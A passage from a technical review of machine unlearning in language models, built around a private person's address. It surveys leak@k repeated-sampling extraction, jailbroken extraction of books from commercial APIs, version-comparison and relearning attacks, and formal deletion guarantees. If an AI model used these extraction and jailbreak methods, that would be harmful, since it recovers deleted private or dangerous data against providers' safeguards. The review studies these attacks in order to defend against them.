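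The pattern probably comes from what each method trains the model to do. Refusal training and DPO teach it to refuse requests that look like plain questions. Gradient ascent and NPO make particular tokens less probable, such as "1947" in text about Stephen King's birth. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter such as "A", which the training hasn't made less probable. So someone might get further by offering the model four house numbers on Alder Lane than by asking where Hale lives.

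Some of the apparent forgetting was also broader damage to the model. In Mistral, NPO cut the probability of correct letter-by-letter answers by 80% for people the model was supposed to forget, but also by 72% for people it was supposed to remember.

Ye and colleagues propose Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), which changes a single weight matrix so that the model's internal representation of one person becomes that of another. The model might then answer a question about Stephen King with facts about Donald Trump. On Llama 3, ROCR beat the other methods in all four formats, but the correct multiple-choice letter still had a probability of 54%. ROCR would also be an awkward choice for a private person, since the model would attach somebody else's details to Hale's name.

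### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks record one reply per question and use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This can hide a leak completely. Suppose fine-tuning has lowered the probability of "14" after "Marta Hale lives at" from 0.6 to 0.012 and changed nothing else. Greedy decoding will never produce the address, so the benchmark records a success. If the API samples, however, "14" comes up about once in 80 replies, and "Alder" and "Lane" then follow with their old probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, so the whole address appears in about 1% of replies.

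As the earlier example showed, a 1% leak has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent replies, which is 1 − 0.99^100. In general, a leak with probability p per reply appears at least once in k replies with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1% of replies reveal the address, someone limited to ten questions has just under a 10% chance of seeing it, and someone who wants a 95% chance needs 299 replies. If the provider reduces the leak rate to one in ten thousand, that number rises to about 30,000. Leaks also add up across users. At the 1% rate, a thousand customers who each ask once would receive the address ten times on average.

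Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, built a measure on this idea. They score each reply from 0 to 1 according to how much of the forgotten answer it contains. If S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independent replies to the same question, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

which is the expected score of the most revealing reply. When a reply simply leaks or doesn't, leak@k is the probability of at least one leak. To estimate it, they drew 200 replies per question. If c of the 200 leak, the estimate is

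1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten leaks in 200 replies, for example, the estimate for k = 8 is 34%. (With no leaks it is zero for every k, although 200 clean replies can't rule out a leak rate of one in a thousand.)

Their TOFU test used a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, and the version of the benchmark in which the model must forget 10% of the authors. Another model judged whether each reply implied the true answer. The table gives the average leak@k as a percentage when the model samples from all possible tokens. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, BLUR-NPO refines NPO, and LoUK is another fine-tuning method.

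| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 32 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| Retrained reference | 16.9 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 57.0 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 43.7 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 60.2 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. I would read the table more cautiously, because the retrained reference model, which never saw the forgotten authors, still gets 62% of the questions right at least once in 128 tries by guessing. GradDiff and NPO leak more than the reference, which suggests that some of the original information still reaches their outputs. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than the reference in every column, so it seems odd to say that they failed to forget.

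The measure also assumes an examiner who knows the right answer, whereas a customer would have to pick it out from the 128 replies.

Leak rates also differ widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Of NPO's replies, 20.6% leaked. If every question leaked at that rate, 84% would leak within eight replies, but the table gives 48%. So some questions must leak repeatedly while others hardly ever do, and Hale can't tell from the average which kind hers is.

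Earlier work on ordinary memorisation made a similar case for looking at items one by one. Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied Llama and OPT, on which nobody had attempted unlearning. They gave each model 50 tokens of a training passage and calculated the probability that it would continue correctly. The usual measure, which allows one try per passage, understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14 compared with 30 tries. They also found that tokens late in a passage could be ten times easier to extract than early ones. This fits the example of Hale's address, where nearly all the protection comes from the first token.

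Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on news articles, scoring each reply by the share of words from the short correct answer that it contained. For NPO, the average score of the most revealing reply rose from 23% with one reply to 94% with 128, nearly as high as the original model's 97%. One question asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The NPO model gave an irrelevant reply about debris under greedy decoding, but one of 64 sampled replies contained the correct number, 669. The retrained model also produced 669 within 64 tries, so this example is weak evidence.

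The WMDP results have a similar weakness. With RMU on Zephyr, accuracy on biology questions rose as the number of replies grew, but random guessing among four options has a 90% chance of hitting the right one within eight tries. Better evidence is that replies written without answer options also became more revealing. With NPO, accuracy stayed at 26% however many replies the researchers drew, because NPO had wrecked the model's answers on the subject. The model produced gibberish, and when the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as an option, it chose that more than 90% of the time.

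A provider can reduce this kind of leak without changing the weights. Sampling software usually has a temperature setting, which makes improbable tokens more or less likely, and a top-p setting, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together account for a share p of the probability. Top-p mattered more. On TOFU, asking repeatedly gained almost nothing when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but it gained a good deal when top-p was 1.0, even at a low temperature. In Hale's case, a token with a probability of 0.012 would almost never be among the tokens that make up the top fifth of the probability, but this protects Hale only if customers can't change the setting. A low top-p also makes replies less varied, although answers about the retained authors were about as good either way.

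### Getting books out of commercial systems

Most of these experiments used small open models. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The researchers queried the systems through their APIs in August and September 2025 and received text but no probabilities. The systems had safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but nobody had shown that any of them had unlearned a book. The study therefore tests refusals and filters on models that had memorised some of the text.

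The researchers gave each model only the opening lines of a book and tried to recover the rest over many requests. Gemini and Grok complied without a jailbreak. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers ran an automated search for one. For the first Harry Potter novel, the search took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

They measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the system reproduced in the right order within long, almost word-for-word passages. They joined matching stretches of text if only a few words separated them, then discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. Coincidences are therefore unlikely to count, but the measure probably misses some real copying, such as passages reproduced out of order. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs exclude the search for a jailbreak.

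| System | Jailbreak | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers also recovered at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude. But most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and GPT-4.1 produced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the attempt failed on every model, as expected. A low percentage can still be a lot of text, since 4% of the Harry Potter novel is about 3,200 words.

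Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the systems, because they adjusted the settings for each one separately and mostly report the best run. They also chose mainly books that an open Llama model was already known to have memorised heavily. Hale's address is a different sort of target, since a page that appeared once in the training data would probably be memorised much less strongly than a famous novel, although an address is also much shorter.

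The GPT-4.1 results show that a refusal is weak evidence about what a model has memorised. The model always refused to continue at some point, usually at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they worked through the books chapter by chapter and retried after refusals. The same request could fail once and succeed later, even at temperature zero. Repeated sampling may therefore raise the chance of getting past refusals too, and a provider that tests each question only once could miss this.

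The researchers notified the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's own interface, but the method still worked on some of the systems.

### Filters and fine-tuned models fail differently

Fine-tuned suppression usually only makes the answer less probable, by an amount that depends on the format of the question, so a patient user may eventually get it. A filter, like the router in CBD, gives no protection on the questions it misses, because they go to the unchanged model.

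If a filter checks only the question and always treats the same wording the same way, repeating a blocked question such as "Where does Marta Hale live?" achieves nothing. But if the filter misses a question about "the Hale house", the first reply has a 51% chance of containing the address. Repetition is therefore a bigger problem for fine-tuned models than for this kind of filter, while new wordings are a problem for both. For a filter that checks replies, the risk from repetition falls between the two, because each sampled reply is another chance for the filter to miss something.

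Filters can also learn the wrong thing from their training examples. Thaker, Hu and colleagues looked at why the early version of embedding-corrupted prompts did so well on WMDP. The test software put a line naming the subject before each question, and the harmless subjects generally had "college" in their names, so its classifier could sort the questions by that word. Without the line, the classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

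Thaker, Hu and colleagues' classifier struggled with unfamiliar formats, as fine-tuned models do. After training on WMDP's articles, it did no better than chance at recognising WMDP's multiple-choice questions. After training on half of the questions, it worked well on the other half and reduced accuracy on biology from 63.7% to 31.7%, about the same as RMU. To build a good filter, a provider therefore needs examples of how people actually ask. They suggest collecting these from real users after launch, which is sensible, but the filter would be less effective until enough examples had been collected.

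A provider could use both defences. If a filter misses 7% of wordings and the fine-tuned model behind it leaks the address 1% of the time, a randomly worded question has a 0.07% chance of revealing it, assuming the two failures are unrelated. But someone who has found a wording that the filter misses can keep using it, and their chance of getting the address within 100 replies is again 63%.

### Methods that resisted repeated sampling

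Two recent methods did much better than the ones above. Both train on replies the model produces during unlearning, while most earlier methods train on a fixed set of texts.

Reisizadeh and colleagues call theirs Robust Unlearning under Leak@k (RULE). After ordinary unlearning, they sample many replies to each forget question, add those that leak to the forget set and train again. They repeat this for several rounds, so the model also unlearns paraphrases that the original forget set didn't contain. On TOFU, leak@k was 0.1% for one reply and 4.1% for 128, and the model did slightly better on retained questions than the original model. The method was much less successful on news articles, with a score of 68% at 128 replies. The TOFU result comes from the same questions that RULE trained on. Because other methods carried over badly to new formats, it would be useful to test RULE on reworded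 questions.

Models trained on their own output gradually lose information, a known problem that Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) exploit in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*. Their method, Partial Model Collapse (PMC), samples several replies to a question whose answer the model should forget, favours the reply least like the model's original answer, and fine-tunes on it. Over many rounds, the original answer becomes less likely. The training never uses the true answer, so a company wouldn't need to keep Hale's address to make the model forget it. Scholten and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the process converges on the preferred replies, as long as the model gave those replies some probability at the start. The proof leaves out the errors that real sampling and training introduce.

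In their TOFU experiments, the researchers drew 100 replies per question and kept the one closest to the truth. PMC leaked far less than DPO or NPO. A model trained to reply "I don't know" also did fairly well, but leaked heavily when the researchers forced its reply to begin as though it were about to answer. PMC also resisted this better. The researchers didn't test other adversarial prompts or relearning, and they say their results offer no formal guarantee.

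The two groups disagree about how much PMC harms a model's other abilities. Scholten and colleagues report little loss of general ability. When Reisizadeh and colleagues ran PMC on their smaller model, leakage was 14.9% at 128 replies, well below that of the older methods, but the model's score on retained questions fell from 0.369 to 0.235. Each group found its own method superior, so an independent comparison would be useful.

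Suppressing an answer too strongly can also reveal it. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple choice and looked at the least probable option. With NPO, an option with an extremely low probability was often the correct one, so someone who could read the probabilities could use them to find the forgotten answer. PMC showed no such pattern. A customer who sees only text might do something similar by counting replies. If a model guesses evenly among the thirty houses on Alder Lane but never says "14", then after a thousand replies every other number will have come up about 34 times, and the customer can infer that 14 is Hale's.

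## What do formal guarantees say about a provider that keeps the original model?

Formal definitions of unlearning require the unlearned system to be hard to tell apart from the retrained reference. This rules out telltale gaps, such as a model that never guesses "14". Some definitions also let the provider keep the original model, as long as nothing the provider publishes shows a difference between the unlearned system and the reference.

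### How close is close enough?

Call the training data D, the forget set F and the remainder R. Let Θ_R be the model that comes out of training on R, which varies from run to run, and Θ′ the one that comes out of unlearning. In the definition that Yoon and colleagues use, unlearning is exact if

L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R),

where L is the probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning must produce every possible model exactly as often as retraining would. This is a property of the procedure, so nobody can establish it by examining one finished model.

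Most formal work settles for something weaker. A common measure comes from differential privacy, the theory of publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. Two random outcomes X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with X and Y swapped. So ε limits how much likelier a result can be in one case than in the other, and δ is a small allowance on top.

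Suppose a retrained model would name house number 14 in one reply out of thirty, or 3.3%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the unlearned system may name it in 3.0% to 3.7% of replies, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. A system that never names it, such as one that always gives a fixed refusal, fails the guarantee for any ε unless δ is at least one in thirty.

X and Y can be the weights themselves or only the behaviour, which Yoon and colleagues describe as the model's output under a fixed distribution of prompts and a fixed rule for picking tokens. This matters a lot for an API because indistinguishable weights make anything a user can compute from them indistinguishable too, even a million answers, while a guarantee that covers only single answers may not hold for a long series of them.

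A guarantee about answers has to cover everything a user can collect, including answers to repeated questions. As an extreme case, suppose retraining produces, with equal probability, a model that always answers "14" or a model that always answers "9". The unlearned system instead tosses a fair coin for each reply to choose between the two answers. Any one reply has the same distribution in both cases, so ε for a single reply is zero. But a user who asks ten times and gets a mixture of the two numbers knows that this isn't a retrained model.

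### A secret model and a published one

The closest formal counterpart of output-level unlearning comes from Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*. They separate the model that a provider stores from the version that it publishes, and they require only that

publish(updated model) and publish(retrained model)

be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable after every deletion. The stored model can be a "secret state" that still carries information about deleted records. If the provider can discard that model and work from the published version alone, so that everything it saves meets the standard, Neel and colleagues call the unlearning "perfect".

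They publish a noisy copy of the weights. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) uses the same framework but also counts a model's predictions as something a provider might publish, which brings it closer to the API setting. The original model would then be the secret state, and the filter and API together would be the publishing step.

The procedure in *Descent-to-Delete* is simple:

1. The provider trains a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its data.
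2. When someone asks for a deletion, the provider removes the record and continues training from the stored model for a fixed number of steps.
3. It adds random noise to every weight and publishes the result.
4. It stores the version without noise for next time. In the perfect variant, it keeps only the noisy one.

This works because of what the theorem assumes about the loss. In the main case the loss is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Let m be the least curvature of the bowl, M the greatest, L the steepest slope for any record and n the number of records. Then adding or deleting one record moves the lowest point by at most 2L/(mn). Each training step also shrinks the distance to the lowest point by a factor of at least

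γ = (M − m) / (M + m).

If M is three times m, then γ is one half, and ten steps shrink the distance about a thousandfold. Retraining and updating both end very near the same point, and a little noise hides the remaining gap.

For strongly convex losses, Neel and colleagues get the same broad trade-off between accuracy and computation without the secret state, provided each update runs long enough to recover from the noise. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, such as one shaped like a valley with a flat floor, they add a penalty term that makes the loss strongly convex. They have no useful version of this procedure without a secret state. They also acknowledge that a secret state requires more trust in the security of the provider's systems.

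Language models don't meet these assumptions. Their loss has many low points, so retraining without Hale's page could end at quite different weights from those reached by continuing from the old model. There is no comparable limit on the gap, so nobody can calculate how much noise would hide it. Chourasia and Shah prove a result for non-convex losses that doesn't rely on any secret state, but it requires a smooth, bounded loss and calibrated noise at every training step, which developers don't ordinarily add when training large language models.

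The theorems therefore show that keeping the old model is logically compatible with meeting a rigorous standard for what outsiders see, but they don't guarantee that a filter in front of a language model meets that standard.

### Small leaks can add up

Chourasia and Shah object that the standard limits what each release reveals on its own, while an observer may see any number of releases. They back this up with a deliberately badly behaved provider:

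1. The provider publishes a count, such as the number of people in its records who live on Alder Lane, and updates it after every change to the records.
2. It also keeps a secret tally of the people it has deleted who lived there.
3. At update number i, it divides the tally by i, adds the result to the true count and then adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε.

Each update deletes at most one person, so the illicit addition is never more than 1, and the noise is large enough to hide a difference of that size. Every release passes the (ε, 0) test. But if Hale lived on the lane, she stays in the tally forever and raises release number j by 1/j. The worst-case evidence about her, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, is ε/j for that release. If the provider deleted her at update i, the total is

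ε/i + ε/(i+1) + ε/(i+2) + …,

which grows without limit.

Chourasia and Shah's proof is too weak to support their conclusion that the observer can eventually identify the deleted record. The worst-case evidence grows without limit, but the shifts in the count shrink so quickly that the average evidence stays finite. With ε = 0.1 and even starting odds, someone who watched forever would guess correctly at most about 53% of the time.

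The objection does hold if the provider also adds Hale's own value (1 if she lived on the lane, 0 if not) to every release, with the same noise. Each release still passes. With ε = 0.1, the noise in one release has a standard deviation of about 14, but over 10,000 releases the average is off by only about 0.14. An observer who knows the true count can then easily tell whether Hale lived on the lane.

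Their remedy is to ban secret states. That would rule out a filter over the original model, which is about as large a secret state as a provider could have. The ban seems too strict for the question at hand. The objection proves that a provider with a secret state can leak slowly and still meet the standard, not that every such provider does. If a filter made the answers independent of Hale's page, a thousand answers would reveal no more about it than one. But filters usually leave a small dependence.

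Small dependence per answer can become large over a conversation. Suppose the provider's suppressed model and one particular retrained model are both fixed, and each answer is a fresh sample. If no answer is more than e^0.01 times as likely (about 1% more likely) from one model as from the other, then ε = 0.01 per answer. Over 1,000 answers the limits add up to ε = 10, so the complete set of answers could be up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely under one model as under the other.

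That figure is an upper bound, reached only if every answer points in the same direction as strongly as the limit allows. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows by no more than about ε²/2 per answer. After 1,000 answers it would be at most about 0.05, a ratio of roughly 1.05, which is very weak evidence. After 100,000 answers it could reach 5, a ratio of about 150. A cap on queries can therefore help a lot when the difference per answer is tiny. It helps much less against the leaks described earlier, where a user who repeats a question may be given the address.

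Chourasia and Shah also object to using retraining as the standard, which helps the case for filters. A provider that replaced its system with a fixed, untrained model would reveal nothing about anyone whose data it had deleted, yet it would fail every comparison with retraining. They instead ask whether the published model is close to something that doesn't depend on the deleted record. By that test, a system that refuses to give anybody's home address could protect Hale without imitating a retrained model, though a refusal that applies only to Hale would still depend on her.

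### Other people's requests, and other people's data

Even exact retraining can reveal a deleted record if people's requests depend on the model's earlier outputs. Chourasia and Shah give an example in which the model is the sum of its training data. The data are −2, x and 2, where x is either −1 or 1, and an observer wants to learn x.

In the first case, the published sum is −1. Everyone with a negative number then withdraws it, and the retrained model gives 2. In the second case, the sum is 1, everyone with a positive number withdraws it, and the retrained model gives −2. An observer who knows how people react can work out from the final number alone which value the original data contained, even though the provider retrained perfectly.

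Something similar could happen to Hale. If the model reveals her address and her alarmed neighbours all ask for deletion too, the provider may end up with a model that has information on every street in town except Alder Lane, and that gap would be a clue to where she lives.

The remedy is to protect the people who remain in the data too. Suppose the deletion guarantee has a limit of ε_dd when requests don't depend on earlier releases, and each release limits what it reveals about any remaining record to ε_dp. If the people making requests have seen p releases, Chourasia and Shah prove a combined limit of

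ε_dd + p × ε_dp.

(They state this in terms of Rényi divergence, which is related to the measure above.) They also prove that some such protection is necessary. If outsiders can reliably detect a remaining person's record, there is a level of deletion privacy the provider can't promise once requests depend on releases.

Exact deletion can also harm people who didn't request deletion. Suppose a firm publishes the total salary of 30 employees, and 29 of them withdraw their data. If the firm then publishes the exact total without their data, it reveals the remaining employee's salary. A language model is a much less precise summary of its data than a total, but the example shows that a guarantee for people whose data is deleted doesn't necessarily protect everyone else.

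If just one employee withdraws, anyone who kept the old total can subtract the new one from it and learn what that employee earned.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

Standard definitions of unlearning don't rule out this subtraction, because they compare the new model with a retrained one and don't cover someone who also has the old model. Neel and colleagues avoid the problem by adding noise to both releases. The pair then satisfies differential privacy with parameters 2ε and 2δ, so comparing them reveals little if ε and δ are small. Retraining a language model in the usual way gives no such protection.

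Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, turned the subtraction into an attack on text. They assume that the old model's predictions are a blend of the new model's predictions and the forgotten text. To estimate what the forgotten text contributed, they start from the new model and go further in the direction of the old one:

log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new).

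Here p_old and p_new are the two models' probabilities for a possible next token, q is the resulting score, and w sets how far to go. With w = 1, the result is the old model. The researchers found that 1.4 worked best for Llama 2 and 2.0 for Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft. They also ignore tokens to which the old model gave an extremely low probability, because these tokens can otherwise turn the output into nonsense.

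Suppose the original model had memorised Hale's address only weakly, giving "9" a probability of 40% and "14" a probability of 30%. Always picking the most likely token would produce the wrong house number. After retraining, "9" stays at 40% because other text supports it, while "14" drops to 3%. With w = 2, each score is the old probability squared, divided by the new one. That gives 0.4 for "9" and 3 for "14", so the drop caused by the deletion leads the attacker to the right number.

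The researchers fine-tuned each model on a dataset, then fine-tuned the same pretrained model again without a randomly chosen 10% of the data. This is exact unlearning for the fine-tuning data, but not for the pretraining data. The attacker knew the first half of each sentence, or the question for TOFU, and tried to recover the rest. The table gives the percentage of passages recovered word for word.

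| Data and model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (MUSE), Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News (MUSE), Llama 2 | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Invented authors (TOFU), Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented authors (TOFU), Llama 2 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers (WMDP), Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers (WMDP), Llama 2 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

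An attacker with access only to the retrained model can recover almost none of the deleted data, which is a good result for retraining. An attacker with both the original and retrained models does better than one with the original alone, sometimes more than twice as well. For Llama 2 on news data, though, most of what an attacker could recover with both models was already recoverable from the original alone.

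The same pattern held in a set of 1,000 synthetic medical records, with an attacker who might know a patient's name, date of birth or date of visit. Exact recovery was 0% from the new model alone, 14% from the old one alone and 21% from both together.

Wu and colleagues say the attack could work through an API if the attacker saved the old model's logits during an earlier attempt. This is possible but more limited than having both models available, because the method needs the old model's predictions after each token of the new guess. Saved logits cover only the continuations the attacker already tried, so the attacker can no longer compare the two models once the guess departs from those.

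One defence is to add unrelated text during retraining, but even ten times as much as the deleted text reduced recovery only slightly. Another is to add noise to the training steps. Enough noise brought recovery down to roughly what the old model gave by itself, but it badly damaged the new model.

### Reconstruction without knowing how the text begins

*TRACE* (2026) presents an attack on models that a provider has fine-tuned to forget text. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the deleted text but, in the attack's main form, has the model's weights from before and after unlearning. Unlearning usually changes the embeddings of only the tokens that occur in the deleted text, so the attacker can compare the two sets of embeddings to get a list of words to look for.

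The attack then builds sentences one token at a time. It scores each fragment by its perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a piece of text:

score = (perplexity_new − perplexity_old) / perplexity_old^A.

A fragment scores well if the old model assigns it a high probability and the new one assigns it a low probability. The exponent A increases with length, so the search allows awkward beginnings but requires fluency later.

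Through an API, the attacker has no embeddings to compare and must consider the whole vocabulary, using token probabilities from both versions of the model. The researchers tested this only on TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights. They used NPO to make it forget news sentences in batches of eight. The table shows the percentage of sentences that the attack recovered exactly.

| Training passes before unlearning | With both sets of weights | With both sets of token probabilities |
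|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.25 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 76.25 | 55.0 |
| 6 | 83.75 | 57.5 |

The attack recovered more than half of the deleted sentences without knowing a word of them, but the model had been trained on each sentence several times in a short fine-tuning run. A web page that appeared once among trillions of tokens would probably have a weaker effect on the model. The attack also needs probabilities for any token it tries. With *TRACE*'s usual settings for this model, the first stage of the search keeps up to 120 fragments at a time. If the API returned the full list of probabilities, extending them all by one token would take up to 240 queries, half of them to the old version. An API that returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens would make the attack much harder.

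The attack's success also depends on the unlearning method. It recovered 5% of the sentences exactly after four passes of retraining TinyLlama without them, compared with 27.5% or more after NPO. Fine-tuning methods deliberately lower the probability of the deleted text, which leaves a larger difference to measure than retraining without it does.

A filter doesn't change the model, so there is no difference between versions to exploit on questions it doesn't block. Only the list of blocked questions changes. Someone who got Hale's address from the model last year can now see that she has made a request, but they already had the address.

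Both attacks depend on access that the provider partly controls, since it can withhold token probabilities and retire the old version on the day of the deletion. *TRACE* points out that providers often keep earlier versions for auditing or in case an update fails. Customers cannot query a version kept on an internal server, unlike one still offered under last year's version number. Neither paper tests an attack that estimates token probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting how often each answer appears.

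### Detecting that a model has unlearned something

A user may also only want to know whether a provider has made a model forget anything. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish original models from versions unlearned on WMDP. They used four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO.

Sometimes a reader can tell the two versions apart without a classifier. When asked about a hypothetical plague attack, the original Yi-34B gave a coherent answer, while the version treated with RMU produced fragments such as "H hyp. Answer". The harder test used general-knowledge questions and ordinary chat, where both versions write normally. The researchers encoded each reply as a list of numbers and trained a small neural network to identify which version wrote it. They did the same with the model's activations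 just before it computes its logits.

Chen and colleagues report that detection can exceed 90% accuracy even when the prompts are unrelated to the forgotten subject, and that larger models are easier to detect. Detection worked better with activations, which a normal API doesn't provide, and was sometimes unreliable with text alone. The classifier also needs labelled examples from both versions, so an outsider would need replies collected before the change or access to a similar pair of models.

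This kind of detection doesn't by itself show a violation of the formal definitions. They require an unlearned model to resemble a retrained one, and a retrained model may also differ noticeably from the original. The gibberish about plague is stronger evidence of a violation, because a model that had never read the material would be more likely to give a fluent wrong answer.

An attacker who can tell that a model has unlearned dangerous knowledge knows where extra effort might succeed. This probably matters less for Hale. The WMDP forget set contains 3,668 questions on whole fields of knowledge, and suppressing one address should disturb a model far less than suppressing those fields. Even a reliable detector would show only that the provider had removed something, unless the replies changed most on questions closely related to Alder Lane.

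## What do tests with access to the weights show about an API-only model?

The company that runs the model can look for Hale's address in ways customers can't. It can train the model a little further, read the numbers passed between its layers, or change those numbers and see what the model writes. Researchers have tried all of these methods on models that had supposedly unlearned something, and usually found that much of the information remained. The implications are less clear for a model whose weights never leave the company.

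### Unlearning for closed models in 2024

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed their test and their unlearning method with closed models in mind. They assumed that the provider removes dangerous knowledge before anyone can use the model, and that an attacker then receives text and logits but cannot see the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally. They preferred unlearning to refusals because a jailbreak can get past a refusal but cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks. Their argument therefore depended on the knowledge having left the weights, even though their attacker saw only outputs.

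A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers per token into another. Their method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), changes these lists at one chosen layer:

1. The developer gives the original model two prompts, one calling it a novice at, say, bioterrorism and the other calling it an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gives a direction, v, that should represent not knowing the subject.
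2. On texts about the dangerous subject, the developer trains the model to shift its activations by a fixed amount c in that direction.
3. On ordinary encyclopedia text, the developer trains it to keep its activations where they were.

If h is the original activation and h′ the new one, training minimises

‖h′(forget) − (h(forget) + c·v)‖² + α‖h′(retain) − h(retain)‖²,

where α sets the weight on keeping everything else unchanged. RMU, which later papers credit to the same work, uses a fixed random direction in place of v.

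On Zephyr, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, where guessing gives 25%. General knowledge on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On the larger Yi-34B, biology fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and MMLU from 72.9% to 69.0%. Neighbouring subjects were damaged more than general knowledge: Zephyr's score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

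Li and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned model retained knowledge that didn't show in its answers. They trained a linear probe on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probe is a simple classifier that picks A, B, C or D from the activations at one layer. At every layer, it did only slightly better than guessing. They then tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of tokens to make a model start on a forbidden answer. It got past the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. This result is encouraging, although they ran the attack on only two prompts.

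### Does further training revive knowledge or teach it?

CUT did less well against relearning. Li and colleagues applied it to another model, Mistral, and then trained that model on cybersecurity material until the loss levelled off. The model's score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They concluded that CUT doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, but they didn't extend this conclusion to closed models.

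The paper's text describes the training material as the retain corpus, which Li and colleagues gathered with search terms such as "web development" and "operating systems", but the caption to the results describes it as the forget set, which contains hacking instructions. If the harmless retain corpus restored the score, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. If the hacking instructions restored it, the model may have relearned the subject.

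Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates these explanations. They let the attacker train the model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then asked it about others that nobody could work out from those. In Hale's case, the attacker would train the model on the suppressed addresses of people in other towns and then ask for Hale's. If the model now gives 14 Alder Lane, it cannot have learned the address from the attacker's training. For facts that models had learned in their original training, the attack recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Facts added later by fine-tuning were harder to recover, so benchmarks such as TOFU, which add their facts that way, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

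Some later relearning results mix the two effects. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a follow-up by the group that developed leak@k, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained unlearned Llama 2 models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of forget-set articles then matched the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, SAM is NPO with extra training meant to resist relearning, and PARS is the group's own method.

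| Model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 56.3 for reciting the articles. After relearning, the models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO scored higher, so they must have learned some of the text from the attack. A separate score for articles outside the attacker's sample would show how much the models had retained through unlearning.

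The clearest evidence that the knowledge survives unlearning comes from a much smaller intervention. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make Llama 3 forget dangerous biology. They then trained each model for a single step on 64 extracts from harmless biology papers. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The models are very unlikely to have learned that much about bioweapons from one step on harmless papers.

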